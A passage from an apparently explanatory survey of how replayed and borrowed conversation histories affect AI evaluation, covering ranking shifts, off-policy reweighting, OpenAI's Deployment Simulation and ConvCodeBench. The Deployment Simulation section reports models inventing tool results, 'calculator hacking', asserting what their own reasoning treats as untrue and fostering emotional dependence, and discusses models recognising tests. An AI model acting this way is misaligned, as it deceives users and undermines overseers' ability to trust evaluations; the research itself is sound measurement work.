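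These rates also don't apply to the whole benchmark, because Chen and colleagues chose pairs that disagreed. Where two models would both pass or both fail, borrowed material is less likely to change the verdict. This helps explain how averages can stay close while many verdicts change. Suppose a target model and the source model each pass 40% of scenarios but disagree on 30%, half in each direction. If the target's verdict changes in half of the disagreements in each direction, 7.5% of all its verdicts go from fail to pass, 7.5% go from pass to fail, and its average remains 40%.

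The average does move if the source is better or worse than the target. Let s be the source's pass rate, t the target's, and f the fraction of disagreements that change, the same in both directions. If nothing changes where the models agree, the target's new pass rate is

t + f(s − t)

The target's score therefore moves a fraction f of the way towards the source's. In the shopping tests by Choi and colleagues, the small Qwen model was nearly 50 points behind the large one and gained about 35 points from the large model's record, roughly 70% of the gap. If every model in a benchmark receives histories from the same source, the formula implies that all their scores move towards the source's score and the gaps between them shrink. The order would stay the same, but chance could reverse it more easily.

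Changing the history can also alter many verdicts when no other model is involved. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit. It kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in the pass-or-fail tasks, about a quarter of the verdicts changed, with 303 of 595 failures becoming successes and 195 of 1,329 successes becoming failures.

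Some of those changes would have happened anyway. When the team repeated 60 of its edits to single replies, 17 did not have the same effect in all three runs, even with the model's randomness set to its minimum. The team also compared edited and unedited histories in new runs, but only for 40 conversations with one small model, Qwen3-14B. Removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score by 0.358. This is good evidence that a model's own replies can make its later ones worse, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens because these conversations had gone badly.

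### When the ranking changes

People often use a benchmark to choose between models, and an error that affects every model equally does not distort that choice. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether borrowed histories affect all models equally. They had each of nine models from 2024 and 2025 write the last reply in conversations begun by each of the others. They used 200 conversations from CoQA and 200 from Multi-IF, a three-turn test in which each turn adds requirements that a program can check, such as a format or a keyword.

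Of the 72 pairings in which one model continued another's conversations, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF gave a score significantly different from the continuing model's score with its own history. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark. The changes on Multi-IF ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 13, while those on CoQA were at most about 4 F1 points in either direction. The largest loss on CoQA came when DeepSeek-V3.2 continued conversations by GPT-5-nano, even though it could still read the passage containing the answers.

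How much the ranking changed depended heavily on which model supplied the history. The score tables show how the nine models rank when each uses its own history and when all of them use one model's history. On CoQA, the correlation between these rankings is between 0.82 and 0.94, depending on the source of the shared history. On Multi-IF, it is 0.93 with histories from GPT-5-nano but only 0.56 with histories from GPT-5-mini. Many of the models scored within a few points of each other, so some of the changes in rank are noise.

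GPT-5-nano's rank changed the most. With its own histories, it came last on Multi-IF at 33.3%. With histories from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 46.5%, tying Sonnet for third place. Part of this gain comes from Sonnet's replies, because the score also reflects how well the earlier replies met their requirements. A benchmark that scored only the last reply would presumably show a smaller gain.

To describe the pattern, Khraishi and colleagues fitted a simple model to the changes in score. If A is the source and B the target, then

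change = μ + αₐ + βᵦ + error

Here μ is the average change, αₐ is how much A's histories help or hurt other models in general, and βᵦ is how much B gains or loses from other models' histories in general. In a check that predicted each source-target combination from the others, these terms accounted for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. If all the targets use the same source, μ and αₐ are the same for every target and can't affect the order. The ranking changes because of βᵦ, which on Multi-IF was about +7.8 points for GPT-5-nano and -4.2 for Sonnet. That 12-point difference is almost as large as Sonnet's 13-point lead when both models used their own histories.

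An evaluator can't measure βᵦ once and subtract it from then on, because a model's values on the two benchmarks were only weakly correlated (about 0.2). The effect of a source was more consistent (about 0.6), but that effect doesn't change the ranking.

*AMEMGYM* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants' memory in much longer conversations. GPT-4.1 played 20 users whose circumstances changed over time, and the assistant regularly answered multiple-choice questions that depended on a user's current situation. A memory score of 0 matches random guessing, and 1 matches what the same assistant scores when given all the relevant facts directly. Cheng and colleagues ran the test once with each assistant holding its own conversations with the simulated users, and once with every assistant processing the conversations that GPT-4.1 had held with them.

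The ranking of the eight plain language models, which kept the whole conversation in context, stayed much the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first and second in both versions. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from 0.269 to 0.204 and from third place to fifth. The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.90, or 0.92 if two models with equal scores share a rank.

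Cheng and colleagues also compared ten ways of managing memory, nearly all of which stored information outside the current conversation or condensed it. All ten used the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, yet their ranking changed more, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. The system that ranked first on its own conversations ranked fourth on GPT-4.1's. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also shrank, from 0.119 to 0.075.

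This matters to designers who use the test to choose settings. The table shows how the best system's score changed when Cheng and colleagues varied the number of recent messages the system kept in full and the number of stored memories it looked up for each answer.

| Setting | Score on its own conversations | Score on GPT-4.1's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 recent messages | 0.261 | 0.262 |
| 4 recent messages | 0.291 | 0.253 |
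| 8 recent messages | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 10 memories looked up | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| 30 memories looked up | 0.291 | 0.253 |
| 50 memories looked up | 0.251 | 0.248 |

A designer who tested the system on GPT-4.1's conversations would keep eight recent messages and look up 10 memories, but one who tested it on its own conversations would choose four messages and 30 memories. Updating the memory more often helped in both versions.

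Cheng and colleagues suggest that memory systems are more sensitive because what they store depends on how they converse. Conversation length probably matters too, since the average in the standard version of the test ranged from 60,000 to 140,000 tokens (pieces of words), depending on the assistant. In that version, a talkative assistant has to find the user's facts among far more of its own text than a terse one does. In the borrowed version, it gets GPT-4.1's text instead. The key facts were available in both versions because the simulated user opened each session with the same prepared message.

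GPT-4.1 scored 0.244 in both versions, as expected, because the borrowed conversations were its own. This confirms that the scoring is consistent, but it doesn't show how much a score would change if an assistant held new conversations with the same 20 users. The three best memory systems scored within 0.016 of one another, so a second run might well have put them in a different order. The reversals in the table are larger than that, but they all involve the same system's drop from 0.291 to 0.253, so they are only one piece of evidence.

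### Why reweighting recorded conversations rarely works

When a survey includes too few young people, a standard correction is to give each young respondent more weight. An evaluator could do the same with recorded conversations, giving more weight to those that the target model would have been likely to produce. This is an example of off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded conversations and their scores to estimate how well the target would do, without the target holding any conversations of its own.

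Let hₜ∗ be the recorded conversation up to and including the user's message at turn t, and aₜ∗ the source model's reply to it. For a conversation of T turns, the importance weight w is a product with one factor per reply:

w = [p_target(a₁∗ | h₁∗) / p_source(a₁∗ | h₁∗)] × … × [p_target(a_T∗ | h_T∗) / p_source(a_T∗ | h_T∗)]

Each factor is the target's probability of writing that reply at that point, divided by the source's. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel out because the user would respond the same way to the same conversation whichever model had written it. If R is the recorded score of a conversation, the average of w × R over many conversations is an unbiased estimate of the target's score, neither too high nor too low on average.

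These products can vary widely. Suppose an evaluator has 100 recorded conversations of five turns each. In three of them, the target is twice as likely as the source to write each reply, so the weight is 2⁵ = 32. In the other 97, it is half as likely, so the weight is 1/32. The average weight is 0.99, close to the theoretical value of 1, so the average gives no sign of a problem. But the three conversations have 97% of the total weight. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 3.2, so the 100 conversations are about as informative as three equally weighted ones. If one of those three had failed instead of succeeding, the estimate would drop by 32 percentage points.

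Real language models differ much more than this, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the target gives each token a probability 5% lower than the source did, the factor for a reply of 100 tokens is about 0.006, and the weight for five such replies is about seven in a trillion. The evaluator also needs to know these probabilities. Many companies don't disclose them for their models, and no one knows them for a person.

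The method also requires a coverage condition, which is that the source must have some chance of writing any reply the target might write. If the target would suggest roast chicken and the source never would, no recording contains a user's response to that suggestion, and no weighting can supply one. A language model that samples its words at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the condition often holds in theory. In practice, the recordings have to include replies like the target's, and a few hundred conversations cover very little of what a model might say.

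In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) tried to make reweighting practical with a method called ENIGMA. It learns the weights from the recordings, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the probability of any reply. At each point in a recorded conversation, the target model generates its own reply. One neural network assigns a weight to the conversation up to that point, while a second searches for inconsistencies, such as a high weight on a late turn that the target would rarely have reached. Training continues until the weights are as consistent as possible with the target's behaviour. A final step rescales the weights so that they average 1.

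ENIGMA adapts the method to conversations in two further ways. The mathematics behind the method assumes a process that never ends, so ENIGMA pads every conversation with empty turns to the same length and then joins its end to the start of another. Both networks also build on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. This lets them treat similarly worded conversations as similar, so the target's replies need not match the recorded ones word for word.

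Jiang and colleagues tested ENIGMA on 24 automatic agents that sold flight tickets. Twenty people had five conversations with each agent and scored them. ENIGMA then estimated each agent's score from conversations with the other 23, and its estimates correlated with the human scores at 0.96 on average. A method that instead trained a model to play the customer reached 0.73. On 29 agents built for casual conversation, ENIGMA's average correlation was 0.97.

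That figure fell to 0.73 when Jiang and colleagues used a tenth of the recordings, and to 0.65 when they left out conversations with agents similar to the one they were evaluating. This reflects the coverage condition. The weight that ENIGMA learns is in principle the same ratio as the product above, since each step takes the whole conversation so far into account. Learning it differently makes the estimate more stable but can't supply missing conversations. Jiang and colleagues note that the smallest achievable error grows with the square of the ratio for any method of this kind.

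ENIGMA therefore still needs people to hold and score conversations with several systems that behave much like the target, and it must be trained again for each new target. It was tested on far simpler systems than current assistants, whose long replies leave much more room for two models to differ. Even a large collection of excellent conversations may not help if it includes few mistakes. For the flight-booking task, Jiang and colleagues had about 400,000 conversations between people, but the human sellers almost always booked the right ticket. The conversations contained little evidence of how customers react when an agent gets it wrong, so the team had to collect new ones.

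## When replay still predicts live behaviour

Chen and colleagues found with TurnFlow that a replayed history can change the verdict on many individual conversations but leave the average almost the same. Evaluators often need only the average. For example, a company about to release a model may need to know how many replies in 100,000 will contain invented facts, but not which ones.

The strongest evidence that recorded conversations can predict live behaviour comes from two tests. In one, OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave and later compared the forecasts with real use. In the other, researchers ranked coding models using recorded feedback and fresh feedback. Both are prefix tests, because the target model received another model's replies along with the user's messages, although OpenAI describes its method as replaying conversations.

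### Forecasting a release from old conversations

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before the company releases a model, the team takes recent user conversations with an older one. It picks user messages at random and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply. A language model then grades that reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for kinds not yet listed.

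The share of the new model's replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how common that misbehaviour will be after release. After release, the same graders review real conversations with the model so the team can see how far off the forecast was, a check that few benchmark scores get.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four GPT-5-series models that reason before they answer. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary text chats.

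The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the model. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. All are rare, with rates in real use of GPT-5.4 ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases, Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with the real rates and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7.

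The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, based on conversations with GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
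| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the new model's rate of misstating tool results to within 5%, even though that rate was more than triple the older model's. GPT-5.4 was continuing conversations from the older model, but this does not seem to have made it behave more like that model.

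The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

The correlation of 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is answering, so any forecast that gets this roughly right will correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Much of the simulation's error comes from calculator hacking, and without that category the correlations are 0.95 and 0.88.

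Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but overall it did not. Although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right, and it gives common misbehaviour the most weight. The simulation's misses on calculator hacking and untrue statements outweighed its success with tool results.

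The simulation did better at predicting large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine categories of harmful content. Over the three releases, real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

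This is a clear advantage, but the number of cases is small. Nine of the 13 come from the two earlier releases, for which the team ran the simulations after the fact. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where its prompts produced no violations by any model. If small changes count as well, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

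Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, and this matters even more when comparing the simulation with the assumption of no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong in categories chosen for their large changes.

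The history of the forecasts gives some reason to trust the team but also to be cautious about the result. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. After looking, they found a mistake in their estimates from Challenging Prompts and a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates, both of which had favoured the simulation. With these corrected, the simulation estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, down from 8, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047. They say that this result should no longer count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

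The audit for new misbehaviour has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later audited a simulation of that release, they found it. But this behaviour was fairly common, and it is hard to tell from one case how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

### Separating the borrowed history from a faulty replay

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because replay works differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations. In their notation, 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 adds the next reply to conversations users had with GPT-5.2, and 5.4→5.4 means that it does so in conversations users had with GPT-5.4.

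Let r be the rate of some misbehaviour, with r(5.4) for the rate in real use. The error of the forecast is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and the replay software are the same and only the earlier conversation differs, which isolates the effect of the borrowed prefix. In the second, the model works from its own history, so any difference comes from the replay environment. For example, the software that generates the replies may have different settings, or a web search may return different pages than the user's search did.

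The two ratios can cancel out. If borrowed prefixes double a rate and a faulty environment halves it, the forecast will be correct despite both errors. An evaluator who checks only the final forecast would miss them, and in the next forecast both errors might be in the same direction.

Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the environment used different software from the real product, a mismatch they have since corrected. If they are right, this is encouraging for evaluations that replay recorded conversations, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will say to a new model.

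The factor of 2.5 is also the best available measurement of how a borrowed history affects averages in real use, though it does not isolate the effect of the earlier replies. The users who talked to GPT-5.4 wrote at a different time from those who talked to GPT-5.2 and may have wanted different things, so the figure combines the effect of another model's replies with the effect of different requests. The error is substantial, since assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 was wrong by more than a factor of 2.5 in only 6 of the 20 categories.

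The sample also includes conversations of every length. If the chosen message is the first in its conversation, no borrowed replies precede it. Williams and colleagues don't report separate results for short and long conversations, so a strong effect late in long ones might not show up in the average.

The age of the sampled conversations also matters. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have been better.

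Deployment Simulation generates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This is plausible, since the graders score one reply at a time, and a more realistic conversation can't help much while the replay environment causes the largest errors. However, the result is weak evidence about misbehaviour that builds up over a conversation, which may include encouraging emotional dependence. The real rate of that behaviour was three times the forecast (32.1 against 10.6 per 100,000), though the replay environment may also have contributed to the error.

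### Whether a model can recognise a replay

Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so realistic prompts are useful even when replay predicts live behaviour only approximately. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It judged 5.12% of the replays to be tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. For six groups of traditional tests, including programming tasks and mathematics competitions, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a question looked like an exam or asked for a file called "solution.py".

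The team also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight. These appeared in 0.076% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations. In the traditional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% to 76%.

In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. The results show that real user messages don't look like a test, but they leave open whether a model can detect that another model wrote the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecast offers some evidence. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Continuing from another model's replies therefore did not make GPT-5.4 noticeably more likely to mention an evaluation, at least in the reasoning that the graders could read.

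### Public conversations and coding agents

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for letting researchers publish the chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

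Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. For most categories, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of three of the real rate, which is good given that the conversations were with models several generations older. WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. Its estimates correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The older models' replies and the different mix of users could both have contributed to the errors, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

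Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, and reading it helps graders detect dishonesty. When graders couldn't read it, the average error on dishonesty and similar categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats because their actions depend on files and online services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave this model the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

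They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw the real and simulated continuations of a session side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it; random guessing would give 50%. The record of the original session helps less when the new model approaches the task very differently, which is the same problem Kim and colleagues found with recorded messages to coding agents.

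OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later release, gives the replay environment's median error for harmful content as a factor of 1.2. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. It made this forecast by comparing simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both would largely cancel. This is a sensible precaution that evaluators could take with any kind of recorded test.

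But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous release that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. The method's main advantage over an ordinary benchmark is that its forecasts can be checked later, and changing the procedure with every model removes that advantage. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

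OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. It still uses adversarial tests for dangers that rare, some with simulated attackers that respond to the model over several turns.

### Recorded feedback on programs

The other case for recorded conversations comes from programming, where a benchmark can run a program to see whether it works. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a live test and a recorded version of it, and compares how the two rank the same models.

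In the live test, also called ConvCodeWorld, a model tries to solve 1,140 Python problems and gets up to ten rounds of feedback on each. The feedback always includes error messages from the compiler. It can also include the results of some or all of the problem's tests, and comments from GPT-4o playing a novice or an expert. The novice mostly repeats the error messages in its own words. The expert compares the program with a correct solution and explains what to change, but is told not to reveal the solution. These options give nine combinations of feedback.

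For the recorded version, ConvCodeBench, Han and colleagues saved the programs that one model wrote in the live test, along with the feedback on each. Let x be the problem, cₜ the program at round t and fₜ the feedback on it. In the live test, the target model M works on its own program:

cₜ₊₁ = M(x, cₜ, fₜ)

In the recorded version, it tries to improve the other model's program:

cₜ₊₁ = M(x, cₜ∗, fₜ∗)

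The feedback always fits the recorded program because both come from the same session. If an expert comment points out that a loop sorts the list in the wrong order, the target model can see that loop. But each round starts from the recorded program, whatever the target wrote in the round before. An evaluator can therefore run all ten rounds in parallel, but can't see whether the target would have got stuck on its own mistake.

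Han and colleagues compared the live and recorded versions for five kinds of feedback, using two scores. One is the share of problems solved within ten rounds. The other also rewards speed, giving 1/k points for a problem solved on attempt k. The rank correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

### The choice of recorded model

These correlations depend on which model's programs the evaluator records. Han and colleagues chose CodeLlama-7B, a small model that performed worse than most of those they wanted to test. They reasoned that its programs would still need work after several rounds, leaving better models room to improve them. They also tried recordings of the stronger DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and of GPT-4.

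The table compares the share of problems each model solved when the feedback included all test results and expert comments. It includes the 14 models tested with all three sets of recordings. The correlations were calculated from the published scores.

| Whose programs the models received | Lowest and highest score | Rank correlation with the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Their own (live test) | 57.1% to 91.8% | |
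| CodeLlama-7B's | 66.8% to 84.7% | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's | 84.8% to 90.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4's | 92.9% to 94.6% | 0.40 |

With GPT-4's programs, the models' scores barely differ, because most of the work is already done and any competent model can finish it. Even CodeLlama-7B, which solved 55.2% of the problems live, solved 93.6% when given these programs, close to GPT-4's own live score of 92.5%. This fits the earlier formula for averages, in which a shared source moves every model's score towards its own.

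Han and colleagues found that recordings from CodeLlama-7B matched the live results best overall. DeepSeek-Coder's recordings matched equally well in this comparison, but the 14 models' scores on them spanned less than six points, so small random differences could easily reorder the models.

A high rank correlation is easier to get when the models differ a lot, as these did. The score that rewards speed also depends heavily on the first attempt. Ranking the 14 models by a single attempt without feedback gives a correlation of 0.96 with their live speed scores, so a recorded conversation can improve the prediction very little. The share of problems solved within ten rounds is a better test of replay because a single attempt predicts that ranking less well. The correlation is 0.63 for a single attempt and 0.90 for CodeLlama-7B's recordings. The recorded feedback therefore contains some information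 about how well models use help.

The replay ranking was less reliable at the top. GPT-4 solved the most problems live with this kind of feedback, but it ranked fourth when CodeLlama-7B's recordings were replayed, behind GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Someone using replay to choose the best model would have chosen the wrong one, despite the high correlation across the whole list.

The "live" user in this comparison is also simulated, so the results show that recorded comments from GPT-4o can stand in for new ones from GPT-4o, but they are weaker evidence about human programmers. Han and colleagues had two people rate samples of GPT-4o's expert comments alongside real feedback that ChatGPT users had shared online. The raters found 55% of the simulated comments and 35% of the real ones helpful, and thought that 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones read like a human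 expert's.

### How far the programming results apply today

Most of the models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and the best solved about half of the problems at the first attempt. Current models are far stronger, and one that was given a faulty program from CodeLlama-7B might ignore it and write a correct one. The test would then measure little more than the ability to solve the problem alone, and the best models would all have similar scores near the top, much as the older models did with GPT-4's recordings.

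A new version would need harder problems and recordings from a model that still fails at many of them, and the correlations might not be as high. Han and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length before answering, but only in the live version. One of them, based on Llama 3.3 70B, made less use of expert comments than the original Llama model did. If reasoning changes how a model responds to feedback, a recording that ranked older models accurately may not rank newer ones accurately.

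Coding tasks have also changed since ConvCodeBench, in which a model rewrites one short program with all the relevant information in the prompt. A current coding agent may work for hours, run commands and change many files, so the recording would have to include the state of the whole project. OpenAI tried to supply this state in its Codex experiment by using simulated tools, which need far more than a log of messages.

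### Conditions for a useful prediction

In both cases the user's message stays with the reply it was responding to. Keeping the two together matters more than whether the message depends on the reply. An expert's comment about a loop depends completely on that loop, but ConvCodeBench still works because the tested model can read the loop. These results therefore support prefix tests but not user-turn replay, in which the same comments would follow a different program.

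Both cases also use averages over very many conversations. Neither team checked whether individual replies received the same verdict as they would have live, so neither result supports using a recording to decide whether a model handles a particular conversation safely.

Similarity between the source and target models seems to matter for estimating rates. OpenAI predicted each GPT-5 model's behaviour from the previous model's conversations, and these forecasts were better than those based on WildChat conversations with much older models. However, WildChat also had different users, so this comparison is only suggestive. Similarity is not essential for ranking models. CodeLlama-7B was much weaker than GPT-4o, but replaying its conversations still ranked the models well because the problems it left unsolved were the ones that separated them.

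A forecast of how often users will see some misbehaviour also has to start from requests that users actually make, preferably recent ones. A ranking can use less representative requests. For example, CodeLlama-7B's failed programs are hardly typical of what people now ask models to repair, but a more typical set might contain too many easy cases to distinguish good models from very good ones.

Replay also predicts live behaviour better when the quality of the next reply depends mainly on information already in the prompt. This is true of a program judged by whether it passes its tests, and probably of most harmful requests, where the user's last message is what the model should refuse. It is less true when the evaluator also wants to measure the model's earlier choices, such as whether it asked a useful question or which facts it stored. For example, the ranking of Cheng and colleagues' memory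 systems changed when the systems processed another model's conversations.

An evaluator can test these conditions on a small scale before relying on a recording. For example, they can run a few models live on a sample of the same tasks and compare the rankings, as Han and colleagues did. If the target model already has some conversations of its own, the evaluator can also have it continue both those and the borrowed ones, as in the comparison of 5.4→5.4 with 5.4→5.2. A large difference between the two would suggest that the recording is unsuitable, but a small one would be reassuring only about the average, and only if the replay environment also reproduces the rates seen in real use.

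## How a simulated user is built and how much of a script it keeps

The designer of a simulated user has to choose how much of the conversation to script in advance. A user with too little script may never mention a fact the test depends on, while a fully scripted user doesn't respond to what the model says, so its turns are no different from replayed ones.

### The loop, step by step

Yao and colleagues script very little of the conversation in τ-bench, their test of customer-service agents, beyond the customer's hidden instruction. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has to mention both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief.

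After each reply, a simulated user has to work out what the reply means for its goal, choose what to do next and put that into words. Let z be the hidden goal and facts, and aₜ the model's latest reply. Then

mₜ = read(aₜ, z)

dₜ = decide(mₜ, z)

uₜ₊₁ = word(dₜ)

where each step can also draw on the conversation so far. Suppose the agent tells Davis that the shop allows a return or an exchange on her order, but not both. The reading step finds that her two requests conflict. Her instruction covers this case, so the decision is to ask about the savings, and the message might be "How much would I save each way?" The agent answers that she would save $54.04 with the return and $41.64 with the exchange, and she chooses the return.

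In τ-bench, a single call to GPT-4 does all of this:

uₜ₊₁ ~ U(z, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ, aₜ)

A simulated user can be a single program that reads the model's reply, chooses what to do next and writes the user's next message. This takes little work to set up, and the messages sound natural. But an evaluator who finds an odd message can't tell whether the program misread the reply, made a poor choice or worded a good choice badly.

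The loop ends when the customer model writes a stop signal. For Davis, the final database must show the return and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain both amounts. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product. A score of 1 does not guarantee good service, because the agent may have broken the shop's rules by processing the return without asking Davis to confirm it.

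Writing an instruction that allows only one outcome takes care. If the instruction left out how the customer wants to pay, she might choose a different method in each run, and the database would differ even if the agent made no mistakes. Yao and colleagues therefore tried each draft instruction with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times and examined those the agent rarely or never solved.

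Some faults remained in the customers' instructions. In one set of 115 shop conversations, GPT-4o failed 40, 4 of them because of a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction. Passing those four would have raised its success rate from 65.2% to 68.7%. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one particular agent may have introduced bias.

The simulated customer can be careless too. One customer approved the lamp the agent recommended, but she didn't check that it had the features she wanted. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers do the same and that agents should cope with it. That is fair, but nobody chose how careless the customer should be. That depends on GPT-4, which plays the customer, and a different model could make the test harder or easier.

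Later tests mostly keep this design and add to it. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer in the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench can also use tools, as in a technical support call. *T1-Bench* (2026) still pairs a simulated customer who has a fixed goal with an agent whose tools always give the same results. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives the customers emotional behaviour, which the original τ-bench lacked.

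### From hand-written rules to a trained user

Before language models could play a customer, simulated users followed rules. The designer wrote the goal as a list of items, such as Indian food and a high price range. The program kept an agenda of things it still had to say, and templates turned each one into a sentence. Researchers used these programs mainly to train booking systems by trial and error. The programs were predictable, but they could respond only to the kinds of reply their rules covered.

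Later work trained the simulated user on human conversations. MultiWOZ is a collection of 10,438 conversations in which one person helps another with tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a taxi. Each conversation comes with the goals given to the person playing the user. The standard test replayed the recorded user turns, which often did not fit what the tested system had said. In one example, the recorded assistant asks about price and the user answers "Expensive would be great." The tested system instead asks which part of town the user prefers, and gets the same answer.

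*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains T5, a small language model, on the recorded conversations and uses it in place of the recorded user. At each turn, T5 receives the conversation so far and the goals that the user has not yet met. It writes a label for the user's next action, then the message. After each exchange, a program removes any goals that have been met, so T5 doesn't have to keep track of which goals remain.

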